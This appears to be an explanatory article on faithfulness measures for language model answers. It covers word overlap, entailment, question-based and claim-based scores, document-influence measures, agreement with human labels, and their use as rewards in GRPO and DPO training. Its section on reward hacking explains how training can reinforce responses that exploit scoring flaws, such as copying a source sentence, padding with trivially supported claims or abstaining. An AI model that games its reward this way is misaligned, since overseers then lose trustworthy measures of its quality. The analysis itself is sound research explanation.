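# Faithfulness measures as evaluation metrics and training rewards for language model responses

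## What a faithfulness measure compares

A faithfulness measure scores how closely a language model's response keeps to a standard that the evaluators treat as correct. The standard may be a response that people have written or checked, or the documents the model had to work from. Researchers publish the scores to compare systems. Because the scores are numbers, developers can also use them in training, which changes the model in whatever way raises its score.

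Faithfulness measures are needed because modern systems write well whether or not they are right. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how, over the decades, dependable but stiff programs that filled in templates gave way to neural networks, which wrote fluent text that could contradict its source. Studies cited in the paper found such errors in about 30% of the summaries produced by the leading systems of the time. A fluent statement without a proper basis is usually called a hallucination. Researchers differ on what counts as a proper basis, which causes much of the difficulty in interpreting their results.

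### A question with four responses

Suppose that a passenger asks a transport company's chatbot: "I bought a day ticket on 3 June. How long can I use it?" The company's software searches its files and hands the model this passage: "Day tickets bought before 1 June are valid until midnight. Day tickets bought from 1 June are valid for 24 hours." A member of staff who knows the rules has written down the true response: "Your ticket is valid for 24 hours." The model might produce any of these:

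- (A) "You can use it for 24 hours."
- (B) "Your ticket is valid for 48 hours."
- (C) "Day tickets bought before 1 June are valid until midnight."
- (D) "I cannot say."

All four are good English. A is right and B has the wrong number. C repeats the first sentence of the passage word for word and states the rule correctly, but this passenger bought the ticket too late for that rule to apply. In D, the model abstains, or declines to answer, although the passage contains the information the passenger needs.

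In this arrangement, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents for the question and the model uses them to answer. The context is everything the model receives for its response. Here that includes the question and the passage, and in a longer conversation it would also include the earlier turns. A response is context-aware if it uses the parts of the context that are relevant to this question and this user, which C does not do. Even when the software fetches the right document, the model may not use it. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, observe that RAG models often answer from what they learned in training. To train models not to do this, they built 99,094 examples by replacing names in passages with other names, so that answering from memory gives the wrong answer.

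### The true response, the context and the world

An evaluator can compare a response with the true response, the context or the world. A response is faithful to the true response if their content agrees, even if the wording differs, so A passes. It is faithful to the context to the degree that the context supports what it states. It is factually accurate if it agrees with the world, regardless of the context. If the company's files are correct, B fails all three comparisons. But if the company extended day tickets to 48 hours last week and nobody updated the files, B is accurate even though it contradicts the passage and the true response, which are both out of date.

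*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) deliberately creates conflicts between the context and the facts. One question asks why a tree branch floats on water, and a language model wrote the accompanying text, which presents invented evidence that wood is magnetic. The answer marked correct is "Wood is magnetic", which is false but fully supported by the context. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the reverse case, in which the context says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is accurate but unfaithful to the context. Whether that is a fault depends on the task, and many users would welcome the correction. In a similar case from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, but there "Paris" is a wrong answer because the user asks where they took place according to the document.

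The true response can also contain information that the context doesn't support. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) examined 500 BBC news articles and the one-sentence summaries that BBC journalists had written for them. In 76.9% of the summaries, three annotators agreed that at least one word had no support in the article. The journalists had added background from their own knowledge. A system that reproduced their summaries exactly would therefore have passed a comparison with the true responses but usually failed a comparison with the articles.

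Maynez and colleagues argued in 2020 that a summary may bring in outside knowledge if the result is true. But in their data, over 90% of the additions that the systems made from outside the article were wrong, so for those systems support from the source was a fair stand-in for accuracy. As models gain factual knowledge, a larger share of what they add will be true, and support from the source will become a worse stand-in.

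### Unsupported or contradicted

A response can fall short of its standard by contradicting it or by adding a claim that the standard neither supports nor contradicts. Older papers call the contradiction an intrinsic hallucination and the addition an extrinsic one. Measures differ in whether they penalize both.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines two rules for question answering with short reference answers. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is hallucinated if it contains any claim, meaning a single checkable statement, that the reference does not support. Under factual correctness, it is hallucinated only if a claim contradicts the reference or is specific and untrue. The two rules give the same result for a bare correct answer, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail. They give different results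 for a correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "Paris, on the Seine", the answer is hallucinated under reference faithfulness but not under factual correctness.

The gap matters in practice because test sets often hold references of a few words, while models answer in sentences. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers for factual correctness, then had language models label the same answers. In one experiment, models given a reference-faithfulness instruction flagged 52.9% of the sound answers. When the researchers cut the elaboration from the answers, the figure fell to 23.2%, so about half of the false alarms came from the elaboration.

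A rule that penalizes only contradiction can give a high score to a response that has no support in the context. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scored several ways of retrieving medical documents with DeepEval, an evaluation package that counts a response as faithful when its claims do not contradict the context. The systems with documents scored between 0.893 and 0.902. The same model without documents scored 0.978, because it had no context to contradict. None of its claims would have counted as faithful under a rule that required support from the context.

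### No agreed definition

The literature has no single definition of faithfulness. Most current papers use the word to mean that the supplied context supports the response. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026), for example, uses the term "faithfulness hallucination" for a response that contradicts, ignores or makes up information relative to its input. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) did much to popularize the distinction between factuality, measured against the world, and faithfulness, measured against the input. Its category of unfaithful responses also includes those that contradict themselves or ignore the instruction, as when a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies that it is Paris.

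Other authors define faithfulness differently. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, accept either a known correct answer or the source material as the standard. They say a universal definition is hard to give because evaluators can check a summary against its source, while an open question needs a reference answer. Li and colleagues use the word to mean agreement with world knowledge when the task is open-ended, such as writing a news article from scratch. In *HalluScore* (2026), the context is only the question and the role that the prompt assigns, so a faithfulness error means that the model misread the question. In an unrelated sense, a model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language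 Models* (2025) says many researchers confuse this with faithfulness to the input.

Researchers also define "hallucination" differently. Bang and colleagues judge it against what the model had access to, in training or in the prompt. By their definition, if a model whose training ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, it is out of date but has not hallucinated. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) shows how far researchers can disagree, using a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Researchers who work on summaries might call this a hallucination, while those who work on general questions might call it correct.

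Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation should state what counts as true, which part of it the model can see, and which source prevails in a conflict. Stating these choices does not settle which are best, but it lets readers interpret a score. A ten-point rise in faithfulness, for example, has no definite meaning until readers know what the evaluators compared the responses with.

### From a score to a change in the model

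As an evaluation metric, a faithfulness score is an average: the evaluators run the system on a fixed set of prompts, score each response and report the mean. In reinforcement learning, the score instead becomes part of the reward, the number that training pushes the model to increase. Developers rarely use it alone. They add it to a main reward for doing the task, as an auxiliary reward:

total reward = task reward + weight × faithfulness

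The weight sets how much task performance the developers would give up for a gain in faithfulness. Two training methods are common.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the model write several responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a response's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the four ticket responses form one group, with a task reward of 1 for the correct answer, 0 for the rest, and no auxiliary term. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so A has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. Training then makes A more probable and the others less so, with a limit on how much a change in probability can count in a single update. PPO, an older method, needs a second network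 to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which greatly reduces the computing resources needed for training, according to *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025).

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. The marks can come from people or from a faithfulness score. To use a score, developers sample several responses, score them and pair a high scorer with a low one. Training then raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, with each probability measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. It minimizes −log σ(β × m), where σ is the logistic function, β is a constant, and m is the log of the ratio between the better response's current probability and its probability under the frozen copy, minus the same quantity for the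 worse response. Only the order of the two scores matters, so if C scores above A by any margin, training favors C. In the basic version the pairs stay fixed, so the model can learn the mistakes in them, but training doesn't sample new responses that could introduce more.

During training on a reward, a KL penalty keeps a model near its starting version by subtracting from the training objective an amount that grows as the model's probabilities move away from the old ones. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the amount for a response as x − log x − 1, times a weight, where x is the old probability divided by the new. Before weighting, that is 0 for a response as likely as before and 1.40 for one that has become ten times as likely. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the change was an improvement, and it is often small for a bad response that the starting model already gave fairly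 often. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the penalty as a standard part of GRPO, but some recent work, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), leaves it out.

### Why a good metric can be a bad reward

Suppose a scoring method wrongly gives full marks to one response in fifty. This raises a published average by at most two percentage points, and if it affects rival systems equally, their ranking does not change. In training, however, the optimizer reinforces those responses whenever they appear alongside lower-scoring ones, so the next round of sampling contains more of them. The error rate that developers measured on the old model's responses then no longer applies to the new model's. Researchers call the result reward hacking, meaning that the reward rises without the improvement it was meant to measure. This requires no intention to cheat,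 because training reinforces any response that scores well.

Maynez and colleagues tested a score for how strongly an article implies its summary, and warned early on that it "can easily be gamed", since any article implies its own first sentence. Response C exploits the same weakness. They also used the score to choose among summaries from four systems, and the share of summaries that people judged faithful rose from 26.9% for the best single system to 31.5%. This result is encouraging, but none of the systems had been trained on the score, and choosing among four finished summaries leaves little room to exploit its errors. Reinforcement learning leaves more room because it repeats the choice over a great many samples and makes the model more likely to produce samples like those that scored well before.

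GRPO subtracts the mean reward across responses to the same prompt, so an error that raises all their scores equally cancels out. The harmful errors are those that rank two responses to the same prompt in the wrong order, and developers can learn little about how often that happens from an average over many prompts.

Even with a small weight, the faithfulness term can strongly affect training. Suppose the model wrote B three times and C once in a group of four. None of the four responses answers the question, so the task reward is 0 for all of them and only the faithfulness term separates them. If the faithfulness score is 1 for C and 0 for B, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. C then receives an advantage of +1.73, the same as A received for being right, whether the weight is 0.5 or 0.01. The faithfulness score may therefore determine most of what the model learns on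 prompts where it seldom finds the right answer. Some accounts of GRPO, including the one in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and a small weight then does keep the advantage small.

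## How the measures are defined and calculated

How developers calculate a faithfulness score can determine what a model learns. Most published measures use one of five methods: counting shared words, testing whether one text implies another, asking questions about the response, checking its claims one at a time, or comparing the response's probability with and without the documents. Evaluators can apply most of these methods to either the true response or the context.

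### Shared words

The oldest measures count the words that a response shares with another text. Word F1 combines precision, the fraction of the response's words that also occur in the true response, with recall, the fraction of the true response's words that also occur in the response. It is their harmonic mean, an average that is low if either of them is low, and it simplifies to

word F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the response + words in the true response)

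In the ticket example, the true response is "Your ticket is valid for 24 hours", which has seven words. Response A, "You can use it for 24 hours", also has seven and shares three of them, so its F1 is 6/14, or 0.43. Response B, "Your ticket is valid for 48 hours", shares six and scores 0.86. The false answer scores twice as high as the correct one because F1 gives every word the same weight, so getting "24" wrong lowers the score no more than getting "your" wrong.

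BLEU and ROUGE extend the count to sequences of words. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (Terven, Cordova-Esparza and colleagues, 2025) lists both among the metrics for language tasks. BLEU comes from machine translation. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, it takes the fraction of the response's sequences that also occur in the reference, then multiplies the four fractions and takes the fourth root. A penalty lowers the score of responses shorter than the reference. ROUGE comes from summarization and mainly measures recall. ROUGE-2, for example, is the fraction of the reference's two-word sequences that the response contains, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come between them.

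Counting word sequences makes the ticket result worse. Without punctuation, A shares no four-word sequence with the true response, so its basic BLEU score is 0, while B scores 0.64. BLEU's designers meant it for whole test sets, where such zeros are rare, and later versions avoid them by adding a small amount to each count. With either approach, a right answer in different words still shares less with the reference than a wrong answer that reuses its wording.

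Evaluators can also count the words a response shares with the source. *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation* (Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) used word F1, BLEU and ROUGE-L this way, as baselines for conversations based on documents. Against the ticket passage, A and B both have a word F1 of 0.21, while C, which copies a sentence about older tickets, scores 0.65.

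### Entailment

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An entailment checker is a model that takes two texts and estimates the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The faithfulness score is usually the probability that the source entails the response. Unlike a word count, this score can stay high when the response paraphrases the source and fall when "48" changes the meaning.

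Entailment depends on the order of the two texts. The generated response adds no information if the true response entails it, and omits none if it entails the true response. The two agree fully in content only if both conditions hold. A comparison with a long document normally tests only whether the document entails the response, since an answer isn't expected to repeat the whole document.

The result also depends on what the checker receives as the source. The passage alone doesn't establish A's claim that this passenger has 24 hours, because the rule depends on the purchase date, which is in the question. A is therefore supported only if the checker receives the question too. C passes either way, since it repeats a sentence of the passage. Nandwani and colleagues point to the same problem in conversation. When a user asks whether a social security account is free and the reply is "Yes,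 of course", a checker that receives only the document can't determine what the reply claims. They therefore define a response as faithful if the document and the earlier conversation together entail it.

A checker's verdict also depends on its training data. Nandwani and colleagues tested FaithCritic, a classifier trained on examples adapted from one collection of conversations. Its F1 against human labels was 0.79 on that collection but 0.04 on another. Even a perfect checker can approve a false answer because, as *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) notes, an answer can be faithful to an incorrect document.

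### Questions about the response

Question-answering measures check a response phrase by phrase rather than giving one verdict on the whole. A question generator picks phrases from the response and, for each one, writes a question that it answers. A second model answers the questions from the source, and the score is the average agreement between the two sets of answers. QAGS and FEQA (both 2020), which were designed for summaries, compare the answers by word F1, while Q² (2021) uses an entailment checker. Li and colleagues group these measures separately from entailment measures, although the two groups overlap.

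The generator might produce the question "How long is the ticket valid?" from response B, with the answer "48 hours". If the second model finds "24 hours" in the passage, word F1 still gives half credit because both answers contain "hours", while an entailment checker should give none.

Nandwani and colleagues describe two conversations in which Q² gave the wrong verdict. In one, a user asked for the genre of the film *Home Alone* and the response was "it is a comedy". The question generator produced "What is it called?" from this response. The answer from the response was "a comedy" and the answer from the document was "home alone", so Q² rejected a correct response. In the other, most of the response was an opinion about a sportsman's age, unsupported by the document. The generator based its question on the phrase "I guess it is about time", the document included the title of a documentary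 series containing the word "time", and Q² accepted the whole response. Q² checks only what the generator asks about, and it ignores the conversation that would make the questions sensible. A response such as D, "I cannot say", contains no factual phrase to ask about.

### Claims: precision

A long response usually mixes sound and unsound statements. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that a sentence by the ChatGPT of the time held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. They proposed splitting a response into claims and checking each of them. If a response makes T claims and the source supports S of them,

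claim precision = S / T

FActScore is the average of this fraction over the responses to a set of prompts. Min and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia because the method relies on assumptions that biographies satisfy fairly well. *OpenFActScore* (2025) restates these assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself.

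In RAG, the standard is the retrieved text. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, gave the method that many evaluation packages now follow, which has two steps:

1. A language model receives the question and the answer, and rewrites each sentence of the answer as one or more statements.
2. A language model receives the context and the statements, and returns a yes or no for each, with a brief explanation.

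The score is the number of yes verdicts divided by the number of statements. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the same formula and a variant in which a small trained classifier checks the statements. The OECD does not vet the catalogue's entries.

Es and colleagues' published prompts include the question in step 1 but not in step 2, so response A's score depends on how the first model words the statement. If it writes "A day ticket bought on 3 June can be used for 24 hours", the passage supports it and A scores 1. If it writes "The ticket can be used for 24 hours", the statement doesn't show the second model which rule applies, and A should score 0. Evaluators rarely read these intermediate statements.

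Measures also differ in what they count as a claim. FActScore extracts everything, which suits biographies but not answers with advice, examples or comparisons. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of a response that compares a plant pigment to a superhero's cape. No search result will support the comparison, so a measure that extracts it lowers the score of a helpful answer. The paper's measure, also called VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims about events or states, and uses the neighboring sentences to work out what pronouns refer to. The paper also reports that SAFE, an earlier measure, could split one statement about a museum into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place", so that one fact counts four times.

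VeriScore still has this problem. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) gives examples of non-claims, repeated claims and irrelevant claims that VeriScore counted as supported. Each one adds to both S and T, which moves the precision toward 1. The same happens in the ticket example, where B has one claim, which is false. If the checker receives the question and the model adds "You have a day ticket" and "You bought it on 3 June", the precision rises from 0 to 2/3, although the passenger has learned nothing more.

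### Claims: recall

Claim precision takes no account of what a response leaves out, so a model can score 1 with a single safe statement. To measure omissions, evaluators need a list of what the response should contain. The claims of the true response can serve as that list:

claim recall = claims of the true response that the generated response also makes / all claims of the true response

Suppose the passenger had also asked about refunds and night buses, and the true response made three claims: the ticket lasts 24 hours, it is not refundable, and it covers night buses. A response that gives only the 24-hour limit has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3. Their harmonic mean is 0.5.

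In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, Santillana (2026) tested how much a comparison of models changes when coverage is counted as well as precision. He used Formula 1 racing because its public timing data include every pit stop, tyre change and finishing position, so a program can list all the facts that an explanation of a team's decision should cover. Six commercial and open models explained these decisions in English, Spanish and Portuguese. In Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest precision, 0.89, but covered only 0.46 of the facts and came last with a combined score of 0.61. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest precision, about 0.82, but covered 0.84 of the facts and came first with a combined score of 0.83.

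Some of those differences are small. In Portuguese, gpt-5.5 was within 0.001 of grok-4.3 on precision, and four other models were within 0.04 of it on the combined score. In English, grok-4.3 covered 84% of the facts and had the best combined score of the six. But in all three languages, the models ranked differently by precision than by combined score. When Santillana asked five models to include every fact they could support, they omitted more, and their average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

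Few tasks come with a complete list of facts. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) covers one that does, in which the prompt supplies the claims that the response must include, so evaluators can count how many of them appear. For open-ended questions, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a complete list infeasible. SAFE introduced a substitute that VeriScore and several later measures use. The evaluators choose a number K of supported claims that they regard as enough:

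recall at K = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall at K / (precision + recall at K)

If S is 0, F1@K is 0. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the responses of all the models they tested on that kind of prompt. When S is no greater than K, the formula reduces to 2S / (T + K), so raising K lowers the score. Suppose a short response has four claims, all supported, and a long one has 20 claims, of which 14 are supported. With K = 5, the short response scores 0.89 and the long one 0.82, but with K = 14 the short response drops to 0.44 while the long one stays at 0.82. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* shows this effect on real data by rescoring the same responses with values of K from different groups of models, which changes F1@K but not precision. Two papers can therefore report different F1@K values for the same model only because they compared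 it with different models.

*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) calls such targets "inherently brittle" because the right number of facts depends on the question and on how much detail the user wants. It uses a list of reference facts instead. To build the list, a system retrieves documents for the question, extracts facts from them and merges duplicates. An LLM judge then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for importance to the topic. Recall is the fraction of these facts that the response covers. A weighted version counts each fact in proportion to its combined rating, so omitting a person's profession lowers the score more than omitting a minor prize.

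The score depends on what evidence the search retrieves. Jafari and colleagues measured a precision of 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini on the 183 people from FActScore's biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. Min and colleagues had measured 58.3% for an older ChatGPT model on the same people. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse. In the later experiment, the most common result was that the retrieved evidence neither supported nor contradicted a claim, so the difference probably comes mostly from how much of Wikipedia the checker received.

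### The ticket responses scored

The table shows the scores these formulas give the four responses if the checker makes no mistakes. A is the right answer, B has the wrong number, C gives the rule for older tickets, and D abstains.

| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word F1 with the true response | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Word F1 with the passage | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Claim precision against the passage alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | undefined |
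| Claim precision against the passage and the question | 1 | 0 | 1 | undefined |
| F1@K against the passage and the question, K = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claim recall against the true response | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only claim recall against the true response ranks A above all the others. F1@K cannot, because recall at K counts supported claims of any kind, and C makes one. Ranking C below A requires a list of the claims that this question calls for, and somebody has to write that list. Claim recall needs to be paired with a precision score, since a response that adds three false statements to the right answer still scores 1. It also gives B and D the same score, although a passenger would be better off with no answer than with a wrong one.

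Es and colleagues try to detect irrelevant answers without using a reference answer. A language model reads the answer and writes questions that the answer would fit, and the score is the average similarity between these questions and the one actually asked. The score does not measure accuracy. For answer C, the model would write something like "How long are day tickets bought before 1 June valid?", which is so close to the passenger's question that the score would probably be high.

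### The influence of the documents

The passage may support a response that the model would have given without it. Influence measures address a different question, which is how much the documents changed the probability of the response. PMI-Faith, the measure that Nandwani and colleagues proposed, is the pointwise mutual information between the response and the document, given the conversation so far:

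log p(response | question, documents) − log p(response | question)

Evaluators calculate this measure by giving a language model the question and the documents, followed by the finished response, and adding up the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) of the response. They then repeat this without the documents and subtract the second total from the first. A positive result means the documents made the response more probable. The scoring model can be different from the one that wrote the response, and it can be small. Nandwani and colleagues used one with 560 million parameters and found that larger ones made little difference.

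In an example with invented probabilities, the passage raises the probability of A, the right answer, from 0.04 to 0.4, so A scores log 10, or 2.3. The probability of B, the false answer, falls from 0.01 to 0.002, which gives −1.6. C is a sentence copied from the passage and would be very unlikely without it, so its probability rises from one in a million to 0.02 and it scores 9.9. The false answer gets a negative score without the need for a checker, but the copied sentence scores much higher than the right answer. Length can add to the difference, because the score is a sum over tokens. If the model had already learned the company's rules and gave A a probability of 0.4 even without the passage, A would score 0 despite being right and fully supported.

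Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *CONSENS*, use an average over words, so the score does not grow with length. Their measure, ConSens, compares the perplexity of the response with and without the documents. Perplexity expresses how surprising a text is to a model, and here it is the average of 1/p over the words that count, where p is the probability of each word. They leave out function words such as "the" and "and", and words that already occur in the question, because the documents do little to change their probability. If E is the perplexity with an empty context and C the perplexity with the documents, their formula simplifies to

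ConSens = (E − C) / (E + C)

The score lies between −1 and 1. In the paper's example, the question is what David Baker is known for, and the answer is that he is a biochemist and computational biologist. Only the words "biochemist", "computational" and "biologist" count towards the score. Their average perplexity is about 3,978 with no context and 186 with a sentence about his work on proteins, so the answer scores 0.91. With a sentence about an English footballer of the same name, it scores close to −1. A few rare words can dominate the score. Here, nearly all of the effect comes from "biochemist" and "computational", which have perplexities in the thousands without context, while "biologist" stays at about 2 or lower with or without context.

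Influence also differs from support because a document on the right subject can make an answer more probable without containing it. Vankov and colleagues generated questions and answers from biomedical abstracts, then removed the two sentences on which each question was based. The mean score fell from 0.95 to 0.27. A measure of support would have to fall much further for any answer that depended on the missing sentences. The remaining text presumably still made the technical terms in the answers more likely.

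Both measures need the scoring model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Vankov and colleagues say that their scale is not linear, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean twice the influence of 0.4.

Nandwani and colleagues also used their measure to choose words during generation. At each step, their method scores each candidate word by adding its usual log probability, weighted by 1 − α, to the document's influence on it, weighted by α. With α at 0.25 and the choice restricted to the most probable words, the faithfulness score rose from 0.52 to 0.58 on one dataset and the overlap with the reference stayed the same, but the share of responses with grammatical errors rose from 6.9% to 10.2%. With α at 1 and no restriction, the output was no longer English and its faithfulness score fell to 0.34, so choosing the most influenced word at every step did not produce the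 most influenced response. Some training methods use a similar calculation to reward a model for the probability it gives to the true response.

### Choices that change the score

Two evaluators can get different results from the same formula because it leaves several decisions open, including whether to score claims or whole sentences. If a sentence makes four claims and the source supports three, claim precision is 0.75, but an evaluator who scores whole sentences and requires full support gives it 0. Scoring by sentence is stricter on long sentences and so rewards a model for writing short ones, while scoring by claim rewards it for adding claims that are easy to support.

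When there are several documents, evaluators must also decide whether to check a claim against all of them together. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) ran Ragas on one document at a time because of input length limits. With this method, if a claim combines a date from one document with a rule from another, neither document fully supports it.

Evaluators who compare a response with the true response must decide how many true responses to collect. With word overlap, they usually use the score from the best match. If the transport company's staff had also written down "You can use it for 24 hours", A would rise from 0.43 to 1 and B would stay at 0.86, so A would correctly rank above B. More true responses can harm claim recall if evaluators merge their claims into one list, because a short and complete answer will then lose marks for omitting details that only one of the writers included.

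For a response without claims, such as D, S / T is 0 / 0. Min and colleagues left abstentions out of the average. ChatGPT had abstained on 14.2% of the prompts, and counting those as 0 would have lowered its score from 58.3% to 50.0%. F1@K gives such a response 0. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* describes a reward that divides by T + 1 instead of T, which also gives 0 for no claims, 0.5 for one supported claim and 0.91 for ten. Evaluators can omit responses without claims from a published average, but in training every sampled response needs a reward. The model gains nothing by abstaining instead of giving a false answer if D gets 0, but if D gets 1, abstaining is the safest response to any prompt and only the task reward discourages it.

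Missing scores can affect a large part of a test set. In *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric*, Sarmah, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the evaluation packages Ragas, UpTrain and DeepEval on 9,616 answers of at least three words, and had to discard 1,913 because Ragas or UpTrain returned no score. On the remaining 7,703, average faithfulness was 0.44 with Ragas, 0.54 with UpTrain and 0.63 with DeepEval, although all three used the same language model to check the answers. Their different definitions of faithfulness explain at least some of the spread. For a response with one supported claim and one that the context doesn't mention, Ragas should give 0.5. DeepEval should give 1, because it penalizes only contradictions. UpTrain might give 0.75, because it gives half credit for claims it classes as ambiguous.

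Turning a score into a pass-or-fail verdict also requires a threshold, and each package needs its own. To pass roughly 80% of the answers that people had labeled as sound, Sarmah and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.67 for Ragas, 0.75 for UpTrain and 0.49 for DeepEval. To pass 95% with DeepEval, they had to set the threshold to 0, which also passes every hallucinated answer. They recommend first deciding how many errors of each kind are acceptable in the application, then finding the threshold on labeled examples. Nandwani and colleagues instead chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on a separate set of labeled responses.

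If developers apply a cutoff of 0.67 to the reward, a response that scores 0.7 gets the same reward as one that scores 1, so GRPO does not reinforce the better response more strongly. A response that scores 0.66 gets no reward, but adding a single supported claim, relevant or not, can raise its score above the cutoff.

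## How well the scores agree with human judgement

Researchers usually test a faithfulness measure by comparing its scores with human judgements. They ask annotators to label responses as faithful or unfaithful, run the measure on the same responses and calculate how closely its scores match the labels. In their review, Malin and colleagues describe human evaluation as the gold standard, although it is slow, costly and partly subjective. They also report that LLM judges, which are language models prompted to grade a response, commonly match human judgements better than other measures do.

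### What the agreement figures mean

If annotators grade responses on a scale, a correlation measures how closely the scores rise and fall with the grades, with 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect one. If they only label each response faithful or unfaithful, researchers can report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen faithful response scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5.

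For a checker that also answers yes or no, the usual figure is balanced accuracy. In words, the formula in *HalluGuard* (2025) is

balanced accuracy = ½ × (supported claims passed / all supported claims + unsupported claims rejected / all unsupported claims)

Plain accuracy can mislead when a test set contains few unsupported claims. One widely used set has 15,102 supported claims and 1,269 unsupported ones. A checker that marked every claim as supported would be right 92% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing.

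Checkers with very different faults can have the same balanced accuracy. A lenient checker that passes 90% of supported claims and rejects 60% of unsupported ones scores 75%, and so does a strict checker that passes 60% of supported claims and rejects 90% of unsupported ones. In training, the lenient checker would reward 40% of unsupported claims. The strict one would reward only 10%, but it would also withhold the reward from 40% of supported claims.

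These figures pool responses to many prompts, so they can also hide the errors that matter most in GRPO. For example, if unfaithful responses are more common when the source document is long, a measure that gave a low score to every response about a long document could have a fairly high AUC, even if it ranked responses to the same prompt at random.

### Early comparisons

Honovich and colleagues re-evaluated measures of factual consistency in TRUE (2022). In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) credit TRUE with helping to establish the task's form, in which a measure is given a document and a text and has to reproduce a human label.

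Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Can LMs Generalize to Future Data?*, tested two popular measures on news about public officials who had changed jobs. Summarization models of the time often gave the old job. For example, one model wrote "Vice President Joe Biden" when summarizing a 2021 article about President Joe Biden. The researchers' collection, TempoSum, has labeled summaries of 600 articles, with 150 each from old BBC, new BBC, old CNN and new CNN articles.

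On the newer articles, the entailment checker FactCC had rank correlations with the human labels of 0.14 (BBC) and 0.24 (CNN). QAFactEval, which uses question answering, reached 0.32 and 0.38. Three of the four correlations were even lower on the older articles, so the low figures are not due to the articles being new. FactCC's correlation on the older BBC articles was −0.03, although earlier work had found that it agreed strongly with people on existing test sets. A measure can therefore lose most of its agreement with people on a different collection of texts.

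### Results on LLM-AggreFact

The main public test for today's checkers is LLM-AggreFact, which Tang, Laban and Durrett released in 2024 together with MiniCheck, a family of small checkers. It combines 11 datasets of claims that people labeled as supported or unsupported by a document. A public leaderboard ranks checkers by their average balanced accuracy across the datasets.

According to *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), MiniCheck showed that a small model trained on synthetic examples could match GPT-4 on this task. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) reported averages of 77.4% for the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck and 76.2% for GPT-4-turbo.

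The best results have improved by only about two points since then. On 15 November 2026, the highest published average was 79.45%, for nimble-v4-max, and the top five systems were within one point of each other. All five are decision models, which return a probability for each possible answer to a question without writing any text. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports that one of them, Jev, scored 78.6% on all 29,320 test claims, with an interval of 77.6% to 79.6%. A gap of half a point between two systems is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

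Hobbs and Hinson's own system, GauntletScore, which their company sells, sends each claim to several models and combines their answers by fixed rules. It averaged 79.51%, with an interval of 78.47% to 80.53%, which does not establish that it is better than nimble-v4-max.

| Balanced accuracy (%) | Average of 11 | RAGTruth | AggreFact-CNN | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, a general model (2025) | 77.6 | 85.9 | 69.1 | 60.2 |
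| Jev (2026) | 78.7 | 87.0 | 67.2 | 59.9 |
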